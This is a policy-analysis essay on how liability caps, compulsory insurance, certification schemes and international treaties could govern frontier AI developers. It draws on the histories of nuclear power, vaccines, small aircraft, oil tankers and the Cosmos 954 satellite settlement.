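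In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated copies it had downloaded for training. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement gave developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on but no reason to train smaller models.

Compute thresholds tie legal duties to the size of a training run. A company planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could shrink it by a tenth to avoid the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which might be worthwhile for a small developer. A frontier developer would lose far more from a weaker model than it would save on compliance. California's frontier law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, about 1% of the computing cost of a run at the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

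Of the American proposals, the power to block a release would give a developer the strongest reason to wait, because the developer could not sell a blocked model. A developer that expected a block might postpone training until it had better safety evidence, or it might train the model anyway and use it for its own research. None of the reported terms of the Senate bill would clearly prevent such internal use.

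## What happened when earlier hazardous industries faced liability?

No court has yet made an AI developer pay for a catastrophe, so the best evidence on the effects of heavy liability comes from older industries. Congress reduced liability to protect the nuclear power, vaccine and small-aircraft industries, and increased it for oil tankers after a disastrous spill.

| Industry | Effect of liability on activity | Effect on safety | What Congress did |
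|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Firms said they wouldn't build without a limit | Hard to separate from regulation | Capped liability in 1957 |
| Childhood vaccines | Two of three makers of one vaccine withdrew | Little sign of any | Sent claims to a public fund in 1986 |
| Small aircraft | Part of a steep fall, by a disputed amount | Owners took more care once suits ended | Barred most suits over old planes in 1994 |
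| Oil tankers | Little visible reduction | Spills fell, partly for other reasons | Raised liability in 1990 |

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion of property damage. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out unless it limited their liability. This threat was believable, even though companies have reason to exaggerate such threats, because a large equipment maker could have lost its whole business over reactor work that made up a small part of its sales.

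The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability at $560 million per accident, 8% of the worst-case damage estimate. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the other $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, concludes that this removed the liability-related obstacles to private nuclear power.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a pool. If one reactor has a serious accident, the owners of all large reactors contribute. By 1982 the pool and private insurance together reached $560 million, so the government no longer had to provide any of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers:

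- The owner buys $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If the damage exceeds that, owners pay up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors.
- A surcharge can add 5% to those payments.

The cap is therefore

$500 million + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take almost seven years. Congress would decide whether to compensate victims for anything above the cap. In return for the cap, the operator pays even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation it gives up most of its legal defences.

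No American nuclear accident has led to claims beyond the first layer of insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. But Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the Fukushima accident in Japan at over $200 billion. The liability cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

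Economists disagree about how large a subsidy the Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability provides. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated that insurance above the cap would have cost $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. They based this on the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and an official estimate of the chance of the worst accident. In a published comment, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6 million to $15 million.

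Rothwell later concluded that there had been no direct subsidy, in a passage quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. He argued that the pool offers victims more than they could collect from an ordinary company, which would go bankrupt. A Cato Institute article calls the cap an implicit subsidy. These views are compatible because the Treasury has paid very little, but the public bears a risk for which reactor owners pay no premium. The subsidy is large if an owner without the cap could pay for any accident, but much smaller if it would go bankrupt after the first few billion dollars.

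The pool may also have improved safety, because one owner's carelessness can cost all the others money. After Three Mile Island, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings. The institute then took them to the company's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. But the companies also feared new regulation and a public backlash, so any improvement in safety can't be attributed to the pool alone.

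The cap did not guarantee growth either. The number of American reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, as construction costs rose and electricity from other sources got cheaper. Liability still worries investors, though. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times story reposted by nuclear-news, reported that Japanese lenders were holding back from American reactor projects in July because they feared having to pay for a meltdown. American officials had assured them that they wouldn't have to, but had not made this assurance legally binding.

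### Childhood vaccines

In the early 1980s many American parents came to believe that the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) could cause brain damage. The Supreme Court later wrote that its makers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose and set aside about $8 of that for lawsuits.

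In a 1994 study, the economist Richard Manning tested whether liability caused the rise in the price of the DTP vaccine. He compared DTP with a vaccine that lacked the whooping cough component and attracted few lawsuits. The two had similar production costs, but the price of DTP rose far more, and Manning attributed most of the difference to litigation. The comparison controls for general inflation and most changes in manufacturing, so it is strong evidence that liability raised the price, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits made the vaccine safer.

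Much of the alleged harm probably wasn't caused by the DTP vaccine. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy and brain damage had been blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to a severe form of childhood epilepsy. The sample was small, but later research has not confirmed that DTP caused lasting brain damage. Taking more care can't reduce harm that a company's product isn't causing. An AI developer could face the same problem if courts held it liable for harm that would have happened without its model.

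Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, families must bring claims to a federal programme before they can sue. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If an injury is on an official list and appears within a set time, officials presume that the vaccine caused it. The awards have exceeded $5 billion in total and come from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that the vaccine prevents. Families can reject an award and sue, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that they can't claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

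The vaccine industry recovered. Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable, including the 1986 scheme. It compared the diseases they covered with similar ones they didn't, and found that the policies raised the number of new clinical trials about 2.5-fold. The other two policies increased demand for vaccines, so protection from lawsuits can't explain the whole increase. A safer whooping cough vaccine replaced the old one for American infants in the 1990s, after the suits had been curbed, though Japan had used one since 1981.

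Congress had an unusually good reason to step in, because vaccinating a child also protects other children, so a shortage would have hurt people who never bought the vaccine. Frontier AI may also benefit people who don't buy it, but the effect on lives of losing a month of model development is harder to measure than that of a missed vaccination.

### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna, the best-known maker, stopped building piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. The industry paid about $24 million a year for claims in the late 1970s and about $210 million in 1985.

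The timing casts doubt on liability as the main cause of the decline. Aircraft shipments had already fallen to about 4,300 by 1982, before most of the rise in claims. High interest rates, a recession and higher fuel prices all hurt sales, and the government ended a benefit that had paid for many veterans' flying lessons. Planes also last for decades, so buyers could choose from a large stock of used ones.

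However, old planes also made liability worse for manufacturers. A company could be sued over any plane it had ever built but could raise money only by selling new ones. Spread over the roughly 2,000 aircraft shipped in 1985, $210 million comes to more than $100,000 each. As sales fell, each new plane had to cover more of the liability cost of the old ones, which reduced sales further. Even if liability didn't start the slump, it may have turned it into a collapse.

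The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna reopened its piston-engined line, as it had promised. Industry shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure but only 16% of the peak. A strong economy also helped, so the recovery is at best an upper estimate of the law's effect.

The most careful study of safety is Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). It used the fact that a manufacturer's liability for a plane ends when the plane turns 18, although nothing else about the plane changes that day. Accidents became less likely after that date. Pilots have a great deal of control over whether a small plane crashes, and the evidence on pilots' and owners' behaviour suggested that they took more care once they could no longer expect a payment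 from the manufacturer.

This supports Shavell's point that strict liability can make victims less careful. For AI, the point hardly applies to outsiders, but it does apply to companies that deploy agents, because they can supervise those agents much as a pilot controls a plane.

### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 raised the limit on a large tanker's liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the Exxon Valdez, about 95,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $14 million to $114 million. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a federal safety rule, and states can impose unlimited liability. Owners must also prove that they can pay. The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's ships refused to provide the guarantees, so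 specialised insurers were set up to provide them.

Tankers kept coming, and spills became rarer. Worldwide, tanker spills of more than seven tonnes fell from about 45 a year in the 1980s to 36 in the 1990s and 18 in the 2000s, according to ITOPF, an organisation funded by shipowners. But there had been about 79 a year in the 1970s, so the decline began long before the American law. Spills also fell in waters where that law doesn't apply, although many of the same ships visit American ports.

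The main rival explanation is that the 1990 law also phased out single-hull tankers. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) compared American accidents from 2001 to 2008 and estimated that a double hull reduced the size of a tanker's spill by 62% on average. But spills in American waters were already falling in the early 1990s, when most tankers lacked double hulls. In a 1998 review, the National Research Council attributed this partly to stricter inspections and owners' awareness of what a spill could cost them. Liability probably helped, but no study has cleanly separated its effect from that of the other changes.

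The Exxon Valdez case suggests that courts may not allow punitive damages large enough to deter AI catastrophes. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. After fourteen years of appeals, the Supreme Court cut this to about $500 million, ruling that under maritime law punitive damages should not exceed compensation for the actual harm. In Weil's example of the AI-run drug trial, punitive damages would need to be 200 times the actual harm.

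### How an insurer can make its clients safer

An insurer can adjust its prices, refuse cover, inspect a client's work or demand particular precautions. But an insured client has less to lose from an accident, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

Underground fuel tanks provide one of the clearest tests. Michigan used to pay for leak cleanups through a public fund that charged careful and careless owners the same. When the fund closed, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared Michigan with neighbouring states and estimated that the change cut leaks by more than 20%. However, insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction, and thousands of tanks provide plenty of data on leaks.

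In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout describes when insurers are likely to succeed as regulators. Insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, because one inspection can prevent a large loss. They invest more in safety research when competitors can't copy the results and undercut them. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutual insurers, which their clients own, tend to do best. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and uses the results to set premiums.

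Clear and strict liability also helps, because under a vague negligence rule an insurer may find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients keep damaging findings out of court. Trout considers this the worst way for the approach to fail.

Insurers are also poor at pricing dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with Covid, but business-interruption insurers had not, and lost heavily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the government intervened.

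### Insuring frontier AI

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. There are only a few developers, so a specialised insurer could examine each one closely. But having so few clients would also make it hard to spread the cost of a disaster. No frontier developer has yet caused one, so the insurer could not estimate the odds from past cases and would have to model how one might happen, as nuclear insurers do.

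Losses could also arrive all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in most years and rarely more than $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. The average annual payout is still $10 million, but the insurer needs about fifty times as much in reserve.

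Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of private insurance. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in capital beyond what they expect to pay in claims. The $1 trillion disaster in the earlier example would use up nearly all of it.

Insurers have so far covered many small AI failures without meaning to, because older policies didn't mention AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has now issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can use from January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest one won't pay under a general liability policy for injuries or property damage that generative AI causes. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them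 yet.

Specialist firms sell some of the missing cover. Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, insures businesses against AI tools that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, insures AI agents. These policies mainly help businesses that use AI, and they are far too small to cover a catastrophe. Standard policies also exclude warlike acts and radiation, and usually the failure of critical infrastructure. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one source disputed the figure. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost five times that amount.

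Trout would require frontier developers to insure specified catastrophic risks for at least $2 billion, with no exclusions for biological weapons or infrastructure failures. Developers couldn't use an insurer they own outright, because it would have little reason to challenge them. They would form a mutual insurer, since private insurers probably wouldn't offer that much cover. If they failed to form one, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly.

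Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the amount covered, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. A nuclear site pays about 0.3%. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about twice the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run by MIRI's figure. A leading developer could afford that without slowing down, so most of the benefit would have to come from inspections. A refusal to insure would have far more effect, because a developer that couldn't get legally required insurance would have to stop, as nuclear companies might have done in 1957. Trout regards a halt for lack of insurance as a failure, but some supporters of restraint would welcome it.

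### A cap for AI developers

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes copying the nuclear system more closely. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for them, and the developer's liability would be capped. This would give victims one party to sue and let insurers concentrate their cover on one policy. But another company that deployed the developer's model recklessly would escape liability, so the rule suits disasters that the developer is best placed to prevent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and developers could dispute what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind requires.

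Trout supports the limit on the grounds that insurers can't cover an unlimited risk and that bankruptcy limits what a developer pays anyway. Trout therefore argues that the legal limit should be well above what the developer could pay alone, with insurance covering the rest. Trout also doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and thinks it would only reduce AI development, whose benefits Trout wants to keep.

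Kierans and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson's cap limits the payment but not the harm, an objection that applies to any cap. With a $200 billion cap, the developer that could earn $5 billion from a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm expects to pay only $2 billion, so it goes ahead. It also skips the $2 billion precaution that would halve the risk, because this would reduce its expected payment by only $1 billion. An insurer wouldn't correct this, because the cap limits its payments too. In this example, a cap above $400 billion would make the developer more careful, provided that it or its insurer could pay. Trout's doubt is justified only if developers have run out of useful precautions by then.

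The effect of a cap also depends on the developer's size. A company with $300 billion in assets would expect to pay $2 billion instead of the current $3 billion. A start-up with $10 billion would expect to pay up to twenty times what it does now, but only if someone insured it for liability beyond its assets, and private insurers could supply perhaps $20 billion. A shared pool would struggle to provide the rest, because five AI developers would each have to contribute $40 billion to raise $200 billion, whereas Price-Anderson spreads the cost over 95 reactors. Trout would have the government cover the risks that private insurers can't and charge developers according to how dangerous they are, which would require someone to estimate that danger, as juries would under Weil's proposal.

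Lawmakers could instead offer a cap only to careful developers. The tanker law removes the cap for owners who break safety rules. Kierans and colleagues suggest that capped liability could persuade AI companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily. Suppose the $300 billion developer gets a $100 billion cap if it takes the precaution and none if it doesn't. Taking the precaution costs $2 billion plus $0.5 billion in expected damages, while skipping it costs $3 billion in expected damages. The developer therefore takes the precaution but still builds the model.

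## Which tool does what, and can they work together?

Governments had to choose between damages and safety rules long before AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that a law journal published the following year, compared the two with four tests:

- Who knows more about the risk, the government or the people creating it?
- Could the injurer pay for all the harm?
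- Would anyone sue?
- What does each system cost to run?

Regulation here means rules that apply before any harm occurs, so a compute cap is regulation, and a compute accord is regulation that several states adopt together. Shavell concluded that existing practice broadly fits the tests, since societies leave typical accidents mainly to the courts but directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

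### Three kinds of AI harm

Suppose an AI agent wipes a clinic's appointment records. The developer and the clinic know far more about what went wrong than a regulator would, the developer can easily pay, and the clinic has good reason to sue. These conditions favour liability, but it is expensive to administer. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Ball reports that about half the money in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal vaccine injury programme. However, the courts cost little when there are no accidents, whereas a regulator would have to supervise thousands of businesses every year. Liability is therefore the better main tool for ordinary harms, except those too small to be worth a lawsuit.

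Knowledge about a large cyberattack is more scattered. The developer knows what its model can do, intelligence agencies know who is attacking, and a power company knows which of its systems would fail. Victims may also never find out whose model the attacker used. Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape is to multiply the damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that they have to pay. If victims can trace an attack to the developer 40% of the time, the multiplier is 2.5. A developer with $300 billion could pay $25 billion for a $10 billion attack, but the remedy stops working once the harm exceeds

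$300 billion ÷ 2.5 = $120 billion

Governments would then need safety rules as well, for example on monitoring users and protecting models from theft.

If a developer loses control of a very powerful system, it probably can't pay for the damage, and there may be nobody left to sue. These two problems with liability outweigh the developer's better knowledge of the risks, because a developer needs a reason to act on what it knows. The running costs of regulation matter less here, since there are few frontier developers to inspect. But regulators' ignorance is still a serious objection to a fixed compute cap, because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. It is a weaker objection to audits, which can produce some of the missing knowledge.

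| | Ordinary harm | Large cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Developers and users | Knowledge is scattered | Developers, but nobody knows enough |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually | Up to a point | Probably not |
| Will anyone sue? | Yes, unless the loss is small | Often not | Perhaps nobody could |
| Which is cheaper to run? | Liability | Unclear | Regulation, if it covers few developers |
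| Better main tool | Liability | Both | Regulation, preferably international |

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) showed mathematically that using both tools usually works better than choosing one. A regulator who can't tell how risky each developer is has to set one standard for all of them. That standard restrains developers who don't expect to pay for the harm they do, but a developer that knows its model is unusually dangerous has a reason to exceed it only if victims can still sue. This is an argument against giving developers immunity simply because they followed the rules.

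### Suing across borders

In 2023 an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal, but he did not go ahead. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* points out that even this simple dispute raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law they should apply. It also gives the hypothetical example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a downloaded American model. A patient who received dangerous advice could probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer would owe anything.

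Foreign victims can try to sue a developer in its own country, but the courts there may refuse to hear the case. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, an American judge sent the claims against Union Carbide to the Indian courts. India had sought more than $3 billion, and the company settled for $470 million.

Victims who win a judgment at home must then find assets to collect it from. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a $6.5 million Chinese judgment against Robinson Helicopter over a crash in China. But Chevron had almost nothing in Ecuador when a court there ordered it to pay $9.5 billion for oil pollution, and American courts refused to help collect the judgment because they found it had been obtained by fraud. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments since 2017, though a very large award against a leading Chinese AI developer would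 be a much harder test of their willingness to do so.

American law also makes foreign governments immune from most suits, with exceptions that include commercial activity and some injuries inside the United States. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had infected an American resident's computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. Victims of an AI agent that escaped from a foreign military laboratory would probably lose for the same reason.

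A state-owned company that sells access to a model would have a weaker claim to immunity, because selling access is a commercial activity. A private developer with state funding would normally have no immunity, but collecting from it could be hard if it kept all its assets at home. Collecting from the state itself is even harder. In 2025 Missouri won a judgment of about $24 billion against China for hoarding protective equipment during the Covid pandemic. China took no part in the case and rejected the result.

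### When a Soviet satellite fell on Canada

States can also make claims against each other directly. The main example is the *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* (1972), reproduced by McGill University. Under the treaty, a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it causes on the ground. The injured state presents its claim through diplomats and doesn't have to go through the other country's courts first. If the two can't settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission, but its award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound.

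In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canadian teams searched for debris until October and found some fragments radioactive enough to kill. The statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) puts the cost at almost C$14 million. Canada asked for C$6.04 million, leaving out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the full cost. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) reports that talks began almost a year after Canada filed its claim and that the settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

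Canada nevertheless obtained money from a nuclear superpower during the Cold War without having to prove negligence. Its case was simple because one recovered fragment had Cyrillic writing on it and the Soviet government admitted owning the satellite. A government whose AI agent shut down another country's banks could deny that the agent was its own, and far more money would be at stake.

The settlement is little evidence of whether liability deters states. The Soviet Union redesigned its reactor satellites and resumed launching them in 1980, but C$3 million was a trivial sum for a space programme, so embarrassment and safety concerns are likelier reasons for the redesign. Up to 2005, states had applied the treaty's liability rules only in the Cosmos case, according to the International Trade Centre's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*.

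No such treaty covered the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which spread radioactive fallout across Europe. Lawyers interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought other countries had little chance of recovering damages, and the Soviet Union paid them nothing. The absence of a treaty was probably one reason, but the losses were also far greater than in the Cosmos case. An AI treaty modeled on the space treaty might therefore work for moderate accidents at state laboratories but fail for catastrophes.

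### Treaties that help private victims

Other treaties leave states out of the dispute and give victims in different countries similar rights against companies. Suttenberg (2016) counts four nuclear liability conventions in force and explains that they bring national rules closer together. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims bring all claims against the reactor's operator without having to prove fault, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris system now has three layers of compensation, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* puts at a minimum of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together. The total of €1.5 billion is less than 1% of the damage from the Fukushima accident.

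The treaties on oil spills are better suited to large numbers of small claims. The tanker's owner and its insurer pay first. IOPC Funds' *2024 Financial Statements and Auditor's Report and Opinion* (2026) describes the second tier, an intergovernmental fund financed by companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. When the tanker Terranova sank off the Philippines in July 2024, local claims offices received 34,832 claims. The International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025) puts the first 21,028 registered claims at 736 million pesos. That averages about 35,000 pesos (roughly $600) per claim, too little for almost anyone to sue a foreign shipowner over.

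An AI fund on this model could compensate the many businesses that lose a few hundred dollars each in a cyberattack. Developers might pay into it according to their sales or their training compute. Its members would have to decide whether the developer, the company using the model or both should pay. That is harder to settle than for a reactor, which has one operator, because a start-up that adapts a downloaded model might share responsibility for an accident and be unable to pay for it.

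The nuclear and oil liability systems also leave out important countries. China belongs to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, and the United States has stayed outside the international oil fund and relies on its own law. An AI fund without those two countries would lack contributions from most frontier developers.

### Three combinations and their dangers

Anyone harmed by an illegally trained model could cite the violation in a negligence case against its developer. American courts often treat breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, but only if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. In an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. Their owner sued and lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading. Similarly, a court might decide that breaching a compute cap meant to prevent loss of control was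 irrelevant to a claim over a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Causation would be another obstacle. If the cap was 10^24 FLOP and the developer used 1.2 × 10^24, the victim might have to show that a model within the cap would not have done the same damage, which is nearly impossible. A legislature could avoid both problems by making developers strictly liable for anything an illegally trained model does. It would have to write this into domestic law, because individuals usually can't sue a company for breaching a treaty.

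The main danger of this combination is that developers and juries come to treat the cap as the definition of reasonable care. A developer could then train a model just below the limit, neglect security and still appear careful. Courts could reject that defence, as the court in the tugboat case refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues write that voluntary AI standards may already count as evidence of what care requires. A statute could also state that staying below the cap is no defence.

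**Requiring insurance before training.** Under a licensing system, the authority could refuse permission until the developer showed proof of insurance. The insurer would then examine the project before the model existed, but it would look only at what it might have to pay. Suppose it covers the first $2 billion of a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening. It expects to pay

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

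Halving the risk would save the insurer $10 million, so it has no financial reason to demand the $2 billion precaution from the earlier example, even though this would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Officials may treat the insurance policy as proof of safety and inspect less. The licence should therefore require important precautions directly.

Insurance documents can also be worthless. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025) reports that the fund's director urged governments to check tankers' insurers and certificates. It also reports that several delegations were deeply concerned about a growing fleet of unsafe and uninsured ships. AI licensing officials would have an easier job as long as there were only a few frontier developers to check.

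**Protecting certified developers.** Ball's 2025 proposal would protect AI developers from tort claims over misuse by others if they chose to join a certification scheme and passed its audits. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would write the safety standards and audit developers at least once a year. Ball argues that a telephone company doesn't pay when a customer commits fraud by phone, and that the makers of a technology as general as AI can't pay for everything people do with it. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary fraud but weaker for pathogens, because a model, unlike a telephone, could itself supply the instructions for making one, and its developer can train it to refuse.

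A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection, which also would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own laboratory. The protection would therefore matter mainly for cyberattacks and other misuse, where the case for combining liability and regulation is strongest.

Weak certification standards are the greatest danger. The developer in the earlier example could earn $5 billion from a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If all the risk comes from misuse, under ordinary negligence it takes the $2 billion precaution and keeps $3 billion. A demanding certifier that required the same precaution would leave it with the same $3 billion and more certainty about its legal position. A lax certifier might require only a $200 million measure that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.95%. The developer would then keep $4.8 billion, so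 developers would have a strong reason to choose the lax certifier, even though the expected harm would be $9.5 billion instead of $5 billion.

Ball anticipates this and suggests that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end protection for all its clients. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency. But there are so few frontier developers that one certifier might serve most of them, and a government might hesitate to expose the whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. Ball also suggests a milder version, in which full protection would end above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that level, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. This version seems much safer, because developers would still face liability for the largest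 disasters.

### National rules or an accord first?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project argues that it may be good to start with national rules and then seek an international agreement. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so American restraint alone could gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. American rules would also give auditors practice, and China, which has its own reasons to want safe AI, might adopt similar ones. Because Chinese developers copy American models and methods, the rules would slow them somewhat too. Ball sees no current path to a global system but also wants American rules that other countries could adopt later.

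Negotiating a treaty first would preserve American bargaining power, because a president who has already restrained American developers has less to offer. Companies are also more likely to accept costs that their foreign rivals bear too. But negotiations could take years, and members would still need national laws to carry out the treaty. In the meantime, developers would face no new restrictions.

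With earlier technologies, national rules sometimes came before a treaty and sometimes after. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and capped nuclear liability in 1957, three years before the Paris Convention. For oil spills, states began with a treaty in 1969, but the United States stayed out and later set much higher liability limits. National rules can also diverge. The Paris and Vienna nuclear liability systems remained separate until a joint protocol in 1988, so an accident in a member state of one system did not automatically give victims in a member state of the other a claim.

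These cases suggest that a country can act first on its own when it gives up little by doing so. It could require audits and incident reports, and hold careless developers liable, without giving up its lead. A strict compute cap would demand a larger sacrifice, so a government that isn't convinced the danger is immediate would have good reason to wait until its main rival accepts the same limit.

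### Would strict liability drive developers abroad?

If only one country made developers strictly liable, moving a laboratory abroad would by itself do little to shield a developer from that liability, because courts often apply the law of the place where the harm occurred. The developer could still have to pay for damage its model caused in that country.

Moving assets would help more. The developer with $300 billion expects to pay $3 billion for a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster. If only $20 billion of its assets were within reach of the strict country's courts, and no other country enforced the judgment, it would expect to pay

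0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

It would save $2.8 billion without moving any researchers. Strict liability in a small market would therefore have little effect on a foreign developer. American law would have far more effect, because most leading developers have their headquarters and much of their property in the United States.

Nobody has yet measured whether liability moves AI development elsewhere, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. This suggests that strict rules shift some production abroad, though liability may affect firms differently because damages are only a possibility, while pollution control is a certain yearly expense. In 1990, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated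 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer might similarly leave its riskiest work to a separate firm with few assets. A minimum asset requirement or compulsory insurance would make this less attractive.

AI companies have so far been more willing to withhold products than to move laboratories. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new model in the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable, but it kept developing models elsewhere. Meta objected to regulation, mainly of data, rather than to damages. Ball warns that a single bad court ruling could delay American AI by more than a month in its competition with China, but this doesn't show that developers would leave.

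The EU's new Product Liability Directive should provide better evidence, because researchers will be able to check whether developers withhold models from Europe or shift assets and risky work into separate companies. But the directive doesn't cover business losses, so a broader American law could have a larger effect even if developers change nothing in response to the directive.
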